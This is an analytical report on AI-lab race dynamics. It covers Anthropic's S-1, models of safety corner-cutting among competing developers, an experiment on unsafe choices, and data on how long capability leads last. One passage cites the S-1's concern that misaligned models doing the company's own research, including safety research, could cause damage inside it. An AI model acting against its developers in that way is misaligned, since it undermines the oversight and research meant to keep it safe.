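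Anthropic warned in its S-1 that price competition could "adversely affect our ability to achieve or sustain profitability", according to *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 pitch. By October 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026, and it still had to warn that others could undercut it. The two documents differ partly because a pitch emphasizes potential gains, while a risk section lists what could go wrong. A firm believer in a single winner could also have written this warning, because a price war might ruin the company before a winner emerged.

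The filing also covers the automation of research, the usual reason for thinking that a small lead might become permanent. In a passage about the damage that misaligned models could do inside the company, Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, described the company's core plan as "closing the loop". He equated this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

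This is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, not the company's wording, and a short paraphrase can make cautious legal language sound more certain than it was. If it is accurate, Anthropic was describing a penalty for failure rather than predicting that only one company would succeed. Two or three developers could automate their research within months of each other and all stay in business. But for a developer at risk of falling out of that group, fear of the penalty can be as strong a reason to cut corners as hope of capturing all the value.

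Anthropic's position on slowing down fits the belief that the first developer to reach AGI will take most of the value. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would favor a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. A company that thought it could stop alone and easily catch up would have less need for such a condition, although it might still set one if it thought that stopping alone would do nothing for safety.

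Anthropic's structure is harder to interpret than OpenAI's cap. It mainly determines who makes the decisions, not who gets the money. The founders will together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder matters but no right to profits, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. People who expected one company's decisions to shape the future would want an arrangement like this. But founders of ordinary technology companies often keep voting control too, mainly as protection against impatient shareholders.

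### What the staff believe

Researchers and engineers do much of the work that a hurried developer might skimp on, so their beliefs matter as well as those of executives. No published survey seems to have asked them how many companies they expect to share the value of transformative AI. The evidence consists of individual statements, mostly about other questions.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. If settlement follows soon after that point, his forecast implies a high h, and h matters as much to the condition as the size of the prize. But we can't infer from it how much he thinks a winner could keep, because someone could share his forecast and expect five companies to reach that point at the same time.

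Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Coxon's accusation is more credible than most public remarks because he gave up a job at a leading developer to make it. It is good evidence that some insiders see a reckless race, but the race could come from a belief in a single winner, fear of being left out of a small group, or competition for next year's customers. An engineer inside the company might not be able to tell which.

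### Can spending tell these beliefs apart?

Observers sometimes treat spending on computing power as proof that developers expect to win everything. The sums are large enough to be costly signals. Kahn calculated that Anthropic had committed as much as $808 billion to data centers and chips, although the contracts cover different periods and the company can cancel some of them. Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

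An ordinary growing business could justify much of this spending. As of June, Anthropic earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, Kahn reported. If it spread the $808 billion evenly over five years, it would spend about $162 billion a year. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing, it would need annual sales of about $323 billion, nearly five times the pace of its third quarter, when Mowshowitz put its revenue at $16.8 billion. That would take extraordinary growth, but a company can reach such sales without dominating the world economy, since Amazon already sells more than that each year. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to spend. In his May 2025 letter, Altman complained that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use.

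A developer that expects a few lasting winners, as in cloud computing, also has to spend heavily to be one of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from heavy spending alone whether a developer holds that belief or expects the winner to take all and is trying to improve its chance of coming first.

Worry about debt doesn't show which of the two beliefs a developer holds either. Amodei has mocked rivals for buying so many data centers that they might over-leverage themselves, and told Fortune that a business should be bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire". He may have meant that AI is a normal industry in which margins matter, but someone who expects a single winner would also have reason to be careful with money, because a company that goes bankrupt along the way can't win.

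How a developer divides its computing power would be better evidence of its beliefs than how much it buys. While computing power is scarce, chips that serve paying customers aren't available for research. A developer that expected a single winner within a year or two would have reason to turn away profitable customers and use the capacity for research, even if it permanently lost them to a rival. A developer that expected several lasting winners would try much harder to keep those customers, because it would still need them afterwards.

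## What do models and experiments say about safety in a race for one prize?

The condition derived earlier applies to a single developer and treats its rivals' conduct as fixed, but in a real race the rivals react. Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, and one team recently had people play one as a game. In most of the models, a prize for coming first leads developers to take less care than would be best for all of them. Hardly any of the models include customers who could punish a developer for carelessness.

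### How rivals wear down each other's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster.

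Armstrong and colleagues called e "enmity", but it can also represent the share of the winner's financial gain that a loser misses. A winner-take-all belief then means that e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk x of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

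s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 50% or 80%. If a loser keeps half of what a winner gets, two teams take every precaution and five run a risk of 60%. In this formula, halving what losers miss has the same effect as halving the number of teams.

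Every team in this race gives up the same amount of safety, so none gains an advantage. The most capable team wins, as it would have if no team had cut safety.

The most capable team also wins when everyone knows everyone's capability. Its safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader is less careful when its nearest rival is close behind. Knowing the capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, and μ and e both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows the capabilities and 67% if everybody does. Frontier developers are probably closer to the second case, since they can try each other's released models.

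### Profits along the way

The teams in that model earn nothing before the finish, so they have no existing business to protect. The simulations by Han and colleagues described earlier are the closest formal match to a trade-off between a prize and rents, since they include a benefit b at every step and a prize B at the end. They also include a simple penalty for a bad record. At each step, outsiders may discover that a developer is being careless, and if they do, the developer earns nothing for that step.

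The effect of this penalty depends on how near the prize is. In the long races, a prize of 10,000 came after a million steps, so it was worth 0.01 per step, while the ordinary benefit was 4. In those races, a high enough chance of discovery kept most developers careful. In the short races, the same prize came after 100 steps, so it was worth 100 per step, and the chance of discovery no longer mattered.

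The limits of 33% and 78% reported earlier for short races come from comparing two careful developers with two careless ones. If both are careful, they share the prize, B, at the normal time. If both are careless and work s times as fast, they earn it s times as quickly, but each loses it with probability p. They do better by being careful when (1 − p) × s is less than 1, which for a speed advantage of 50% means a p above 33%. When the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, its exact size doesn't affect this comparison, which depends only on how much faster careless developers work and how likely they are to lose the prize.

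Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, under which a developer that is found out loses b in all later steps, as a company would if its customers left for good. This worked as well as certain detection in long races but changed nothing in short ones. The result is the best formal support for the idea that a large, near prize can outweigh the value of a reputation.

However, the result assumes that outsiders can take away b but never B, as does this report's condition. The developers in the model also follow fixed rules (always careful, always careless, or copying the other's last move), so none of them can behave well for years and turn careless near the end.

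### What a month of delay is worth

Gan asked how fast developers would go. In his model, three of them work their way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each decides what share of its computing power to spend on research. More research brings an earlier arrival but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any developer wipes out the stakes of all three. If developer i arrives in month T_i, its chance of winning the prize is

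P_i = e^(−κT_i) / (e^(−κT_1) + e^(−κT_2) + e^(−κT_3)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and with a very large κ the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan's value is 0.075, so each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. This is a fairly gentle contest. The losers keep something too, since the winner ends up with four times as much as each of them.

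Even so, the developers race hard, and each refuses another month of delay unless it cuts risk by the 8.3% mentioned earlier. If a common rule bound all three, a 0.25% cut would be enough, because equal delays don't change anyone's chance of winning. The three would therefore be better off all delaying for a month that cut risk by 5%, but each would refuse to do so alone. The table shows the results.

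| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Early arrival doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan assumed the racing speed in the first row and fitted κ to it. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The differences between rows are more informative. Halving the importance of an early arrival cuts research from 50% to 8%, so a developer's speed depends heavily on how decisive it believes a lead will be.

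Developers race both because of the contest and because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the two causes reinforce each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. Gan also ran a version in which full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. There, the required risk reduction falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders, drops from 65% to 44%.

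One developer's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single developer adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence either, because its voluntary commitments set no limit on speed.

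None of these figures include the effects of reputation. Customers use the computing power left over from research and safety, but their payments don't count towards a developer's payoff. The reputational rent is therefore zero by assumption, so we can't use the model to find out whether a real rent would slow developers down.

A safety reputation is easy to add to the formula, though. Saving a month raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, before counting any danger. Suppose that the haste also lost it customers worth 1.1% of that payoff. The required risk reduction would then fall from 8.3% to 5%. At that level, Gan's developers spend 11% of their computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. For a developer that expects to receive $1 trillion, 1.1% is $11 billion, close to the $10 billion expected loss in the earlier example with a 10% yearly chance of settlement.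 A reputation of plausible size could therefore slow this race noticeably, but only if customers reacted that strongly to each month of haste, which is doubtful because they can hardly observe it.

### Do more competitors make it worse?

In these models, adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, developers demand a monthly risk reduction of 5.0% when there are two of them, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each added developer is another rival to take the prize from, and each developer bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. When Han and colleagues extended their short races to larger groups, they no longer found any conditions under which careful conduct prevails, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer, who then wins.

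Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar result with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

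Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the same critical market size. When only a few firms compete, more resources can make the race safer because the firms spend part of them on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. If a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps. When the prize is relatively small, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

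More competitors usually make a race more dangerous, but there are exceptions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose each team knows only its own capability, losing is worth half as much as winning, and capability matters far more than risk-taking (a μ of 5). The risk of disaster is then 3% with two teams but only 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Gan found that if every developer adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows beyond three. Total danger still rose in every case he tried, up to five developers.

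Armstrong, Han and Gan all assume the prize stays the same size no matter how many compete for it. In practice, more competition might lower prices and so shrink the prize.

### When carelessness destroys the prize

An earlier example showed that D can be negative if carelessness may take a developer out of the race. D can also be negative if carelessness may cause a catastrophe that ruins the prize for the winner. Suppose three equal rivals each have a 33.3% chance of winning and a 5% risk of ruining the prize if they win. One of them cuts corners, which raises its chance of winning to 35.3% and its risk of ruin to 12%. Its expected share of the prize falls from 31.7% (33.3% × 0.95) to 31.1% (35.3% × 0.88).

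D is about −0.6 percentage points whatever the size of the prize, so a developer that believes in an enormous prize has the most to lose from cutting corners. The developer breaks even if cutting corners raises the risk of ruin to 10.4%. If the risk is lower than that, D is positive and a large enough prize will again outweigh any reputation. With such a prize, the developer therefore has reason to be careful only if it believes its own carelessness is quite dangerous.

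Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of catastrophe won't restrain anyone once a race is under way. In his model two players can each deploy AGI first, at a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and the leader then wins a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss C. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the two expected payoffs are

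leader: π × V − (1 − π) × C − I

follower: −(1 − π) × C.

A player rushes to deploy if the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The shared loss, C, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so the player rushes whenever π × V is greater than I. In an invented case with a cost of $100 billion, a 50% chance of safety and a shared loss of $10 trillion, rushing beats following once the prize exceeds $200 billion. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds $10.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the shared loss raises the upper figure to $20.2 trillion but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making players less likely to rush.

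The cancellation is correct, but it removes only the additional loss C. The chance that the prize survives, π, stays in the calculation, and the example with three rivals was about that chance. C drops out only because Tan assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys, which isn't true in the three-rival example. If the other two keep their risk at 5%, the corner-cutter raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 7.5%. With a shared loss of $10 trillion, that adds about $250 billion to the corner-cutter's expected loss.

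The disagreement is therefore about what a developer believes its rivals will do. If it thinks one of them will soon release something just as dangerous, Tan's argument holds, and caution loses it the prize without preventing the catastrophe. But a developer that thinks its own caution makes a catastrophe less likely has a reason to be careful, because it would suffer the catastrophe too. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can hold back if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan's assume that the other side accelerates. The pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier also leaves room for restraint.

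A developer that doesn't trust its rival to be careful has the extra reason to win discussed earlier, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium is a reason to move faster, but a developer that speeds up by giving up its extra care loses the premium.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the *Racing to the Precipice* model also hits everyone equally. Yet the teams in that model usually take some precautions, because a winning team's own safety level determines whether it keeps the prize.

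One of Tan's remedies is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, and a lost reputation would work much the same way. In the invented case, if the leader also forfeits a $100 billion rent when its AGI turns out to be unsafe, the prize needed to make rushing worthwhile rises from $200 billion to $300 billion, still far below $10.2 trillion. Sharing the prize has more effect. If the follower could expect 40% of it, the prize needed would rise to $1 trillion, and with an equal split nobody would gain by rushing. The runner-up's expected share may therefore matter more than the value of the reputation at stake.

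### How people behave in such a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a simple version of this situation with 471 participants recruited online. They based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant ran a company that raced against one other. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between a safe option and an unsafe one. The safe option moved a company forward one step. The unsafe option moved it one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more, whatever the other company chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

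Only a winner or players who tied could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would end up with 59 units each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and only 7 in the 90% group. But against an opponent who always played safe, a single unsafe round turned a tie into a win. Even in the 90% group, that round carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 to 99 units. Players therefore had a strong temptation to play unsafe, since raising the chance of winning from one half to certainty is a far larger advantage than any in Gan's model.

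Participants often chose the unsafe option in all three groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, was somewhat less careful than the other two.

The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. In the simpler versions of the statistical model, the odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but it doesn't prove that the opponent's choice was the cause.

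The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead made a player less likely to choose the unsafe option, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. Among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules could also explain any such effect. Losers never faced a setback, so someone who expected to lose could take the higher payment at no risk, whereas a real developer that has fallen behind can still cause an accident.

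In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose the unsafe option. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company would do.

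### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures a real reputational rent, the chance that outsiders discover skipped safety work, or the number of customers who would then leave. Fernández Domingos and Han list reputation among the features of real races that their game omits. The penalty in the model by Han and colleagues comes closest, but they chose its size and the chance of discovery as inputs.

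D also depends on how much time a developer gains by cutting corners on safety, which no one has measured either. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams can trade safety for capability one for one, and the 50% speed advantage for careless teams in the simulations and the experiment is also an assumption. Gan's model doesn't cover this question because it fixes safety work at 5% of computing power.

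A small extension of the experiment could test the part about customers. Some participants would play buyers, who see an incomplete record of each company's choices and choose a company to buy from each round. Varying the final prize while keeping the value of each sale constant would show how large the prize must be before the players stop caring what the buyers think.

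## How long have leads in AI lasted so far?

People with winner-take-all beliefs about AGI assume that the first developer to reach it can keep its rivals from catching up. No leading AI developer has managed that so far. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns offering the best public model, and cheaper models of similar ability have usually appeared within four to seven months. But no other developer has ranked first on the broadest index of capability, and the leaders still charge a lot for their newest models even though the price of older capabilities has collapsed.

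### Changes at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between March 2023 and June 2026, the highest score passed from one company to another nine times. GPT-4 held the longest lead, at about a year. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

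Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models have, because OpenAI often beat its own record. It led for seven months in 2025 with four successive models, and for six months from December 2025 with four more. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. OpenAI led for about 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026, so the companies shared the lead less evenly than the nine changes suggest.

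Some of the changes in first place were also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024 by scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, but each score was uncertain by several points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point in June 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro is still slightly ahead in another version of Epoch AI's figures.

The table gives each company's best score in Epoch AI's figures up to 2 August 2026. The last column shows the time between the release of the first equally good model from any company and the release of the model that got that score.

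| Company | Best model | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 154.4 | 8 |
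| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 7 |

These lags are rough. The best scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so an error of two points in a score would shift a lag by nearly two months.

The gap between leading AI companies narrowed quickly in the summer of 2026 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50. By 17 July six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The top three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and only three points separated them. Google, which had led Epoch's index eight months earlier, was not among the six. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's newest model (Artificial Analysis, 2026),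 but by mid-November OpenAI was second again.

Both indexes mainly compare models that the companies have released. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use could be further ahead than its score suggests.

### DeepSeek R1 and the open-weight lag

The best-known fast follower is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In September 2024, OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The full o1 came out in December. Five weeks later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

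R1 came close to o1 within weeks of o1's full release but did not quite catch up. In Epoch AI's figures it scored 139.7, well above the o1 preview from four months earlier (135.8) but below the full version (142.7). The first open-weight model to pass o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1's full release. By then OpenAI had replaced o1 with a better model.

Open-weight models have stayed roughly that far behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months. For the period since January 2026, Epoch found an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East in April 2026 that the gap was three to six months and that the leaders' protection from competition was shrinking,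 though Epoch's later average is no shorter than its earlier one.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend on which tests are used. In cybersecurity, a British government institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in the same field. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

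Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

### How followers catch up

The leading AI companies have far more computing power than most of their competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked how companies with so much less computing power stay only months behind.

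Competitors can copy the leader's methods. Developers publish some of these, outsiders work out others from hints, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. After o1 appeared, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power for training.

Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a leader's model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho noted that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass on R1's abilities to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

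Such copies are imperfect. The largest copy of R1 nearly matched it on a mathematics test (94.3% against 97.3%) but fell further behind on a test of advanced science (62.1% against 71.5%). The smallest copy scored only 33.8% on the science test. Followers probably also need to do a lot of their own training by trial and error if they want models that reason well across many kinds of task.

Catching up also gets cheaper over time, because chips and training methods keep improving. According to rough estimates in Ho's article, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1.

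Leaders benefit from better methods and cheaper chips just as followers do, and they can copy their followers, especially those that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Ho concluded that copying and distillation considerably narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but probably don't close it. That would explain why followers have stayed a few months behind instead of catching up or falling much further behind.

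### Falling prices and high margins

Once several companies can match a result, its price falls very fast. Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill in *The plunging price of thought*. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is about six times as fast as the cost of computing has fallen, so cheaper chips explain only part of the drop.

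Their most striking example is an OpenAI model of January 2025 that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost had fallen more than 700-fold, compared with about 40-fold at the average rate. Estimates of the yearly fall also vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cited earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

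The sellers' own costs are falling too, which softens the effect of lower prices. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argued that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies also keep finding cheaper ways to deliver any given level of performance.

The leaders also earn money on capabilities that nobody else can offer yet. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $4. A year later, rivals offer the same task for less than $1, and the developer's profit on it is gone. But the developer now has a better model that no rival can match, and it charges $10 for a harder task that also costs it $4. Its profit margin is 60% in both years, even though the price of the original task fell by more than 90%.

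Actual prices follow this pattern. Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on its index, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind, cost $1.04, and GPT-5.6 Luna, nine points behind, cost 21 cents. In September, OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra's price per token at two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Higher prices may not mean higher margins, because the newest models may also cost more to run. But many customers were evidently willing to pay several times as much for the best model.

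The premium lasts only until someone else catches up. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model at about 40% of the cost per task. Models that run on a home computer match the leaders within about a year, and Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

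### Revenue, margins and customers

Companies have also lost commercial leads. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because Anthropic had focused early on business customers. OpenAI had led Epoch's capability index for almost all of the previous year, so having the best model did not keep it ahead commercially. Axios warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting too, since Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

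Anthropic's revenue then kept growing, but more slowly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with about 144% from the first to the second. After an operating profit in the second quarter, the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

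A November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. That is almost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with less than 50 cents on computing in June, according to Kahn's figures. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a shortage of computing power hurt its margins more than competition from cheaper models did.

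Market shares are harder to measure, partly because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. But as Ho pointed out in Epoch AI's newsletter, most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. In the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models published by August 2026. That shows wide use by programmers but is weak evidence of who earns the money.

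How long a company can profit from a lead also depends on how easily its customers can switch. Some customers use several suppliers at once. Cursor, for example, which makes a tool for writing software, combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. Axios reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

However, a company that switches AI models loses the use of some of what it learned while building a product on the old one, such as where that model fails and how best to instruct it. Xu and colleagues studied this effect with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer sells access to its AI model to a company that adapts it for users. In the second, a rival offers an alternative. If the company learns little that is specific to the first AI model, the developer does best to charge a high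 price at once and let the company leave later. If the company learns a lot, the developer charges less at first so that the company uses the AI model heavily and then finds it harder to switch.

A developer can therefore keep customers after losing its technical lead, but it may have to give up some early profit. Keeping them is harder if they can take most of what they have learned to another model. These findings are theoretical, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how many companies switch or what switching costs them. Changes in the companies' ranking suggest that buyers are not firmly locked in, but in a market growing this fast, a company can also overtake a rival by winning new customers without taking any of the rival's.

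### Why so few companies reach the top

Following the leaders in AI can be cheap, but passing them has so far been very expensive. In April 2024 Amodei said that training a leading model cost about $100 million, that models costing about $1 billion were already in development, and that the figure would reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that DeepSeek had refuted this forecast by training R1 for reportedly less than $6 million. However, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated. R1 also only came close to matching an existing model.

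Total spending on computing power has kept rising at the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent just $433 million in 2023. A newcomer would have to find similar amounts before it had any customers, and existing companies have already reserved much of the supply through long contracts.

Large cloud companies have helped to fund AI developers. Grogan reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft about $13 billion in OpenAI, and that both developers spend much of their money on their investors' data centers. He saw the arrangement as a way to inflate the developers' valuations. It also gives the developers computing power that a new company without such a partner would struggle to get.

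Chinese developers also face American restrictions on chip exports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. But plenty of computing power does not guarantee first place. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 appeared seven months after the first model to score as high.

Grogan concluded in March 2026 that models had become a commodity, meaning interchangeable products that compete only on price. This is true of capabilities that are a year old, which several companies sell for a small fraction of their original price, but not of the newest ones. Contrary to his claim, open-weight models had not matched the best closed ones, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months after he wrote. Buyers also paid $2.75 for a task that cost $1.04 elsewhere, which they would not have done if they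 had regarded the models as interchangeable.

The record doesn't fit a single winner any better. OpenAI came closest in the year after GPT-4, when no rival matched it on Epoch's index, but its rivals stayed in business and caught up. The period so far looks most like a contest between a few lasting rivals, with a large market of cheap models a few months behind them. A company can still lose its place among those rivals, as Google had on one index by July 2026.

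OpenAI's longest lead since GPT-4 lasted about seven months. If the first developer to build transformative AI kept its lead for only that long, its prize would be less than $600 billion even if it made profits of $1 trillion a year, which is below the break-even prize of $1 trillion in the earlier example. But leads may last longer once AI does most of the research.

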